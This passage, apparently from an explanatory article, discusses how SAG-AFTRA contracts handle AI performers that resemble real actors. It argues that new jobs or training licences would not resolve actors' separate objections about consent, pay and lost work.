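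The American contracts would help her only if someone had deliberately copied her. Under the commercials contract, a producer who prompts an AI system with an identified performer's name, photograph or recording must get that person's consent and pay at least the minimum session fee. This rule would not cover a resemblance that emerged from training data without such a prompt.

### Why more jobs would not settle the objection

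Even if Norwood had created many jobs and eliminated none, most of those jobs would go to people other than the performers whose work helped train the software. Any of those performers who were hired would be paid for their new work, not for the work used in training. Consent is also a separate issue from pay, because some actors would refuse to contribute to an AI performer for any amount of money.

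Even if AI companies had licensed every film and paid every performer in it, a producer could still use the resulting character to avoid hiring an actor. A young actor with no earlier work to license would receive nothing from the training deal and might still lose parts to the character. SAG-AFTRA combines the complaints about unpaid training and lost jobs when it refers to "stolen performances" putting actors out of work, but a studio could address one without addressing the other.
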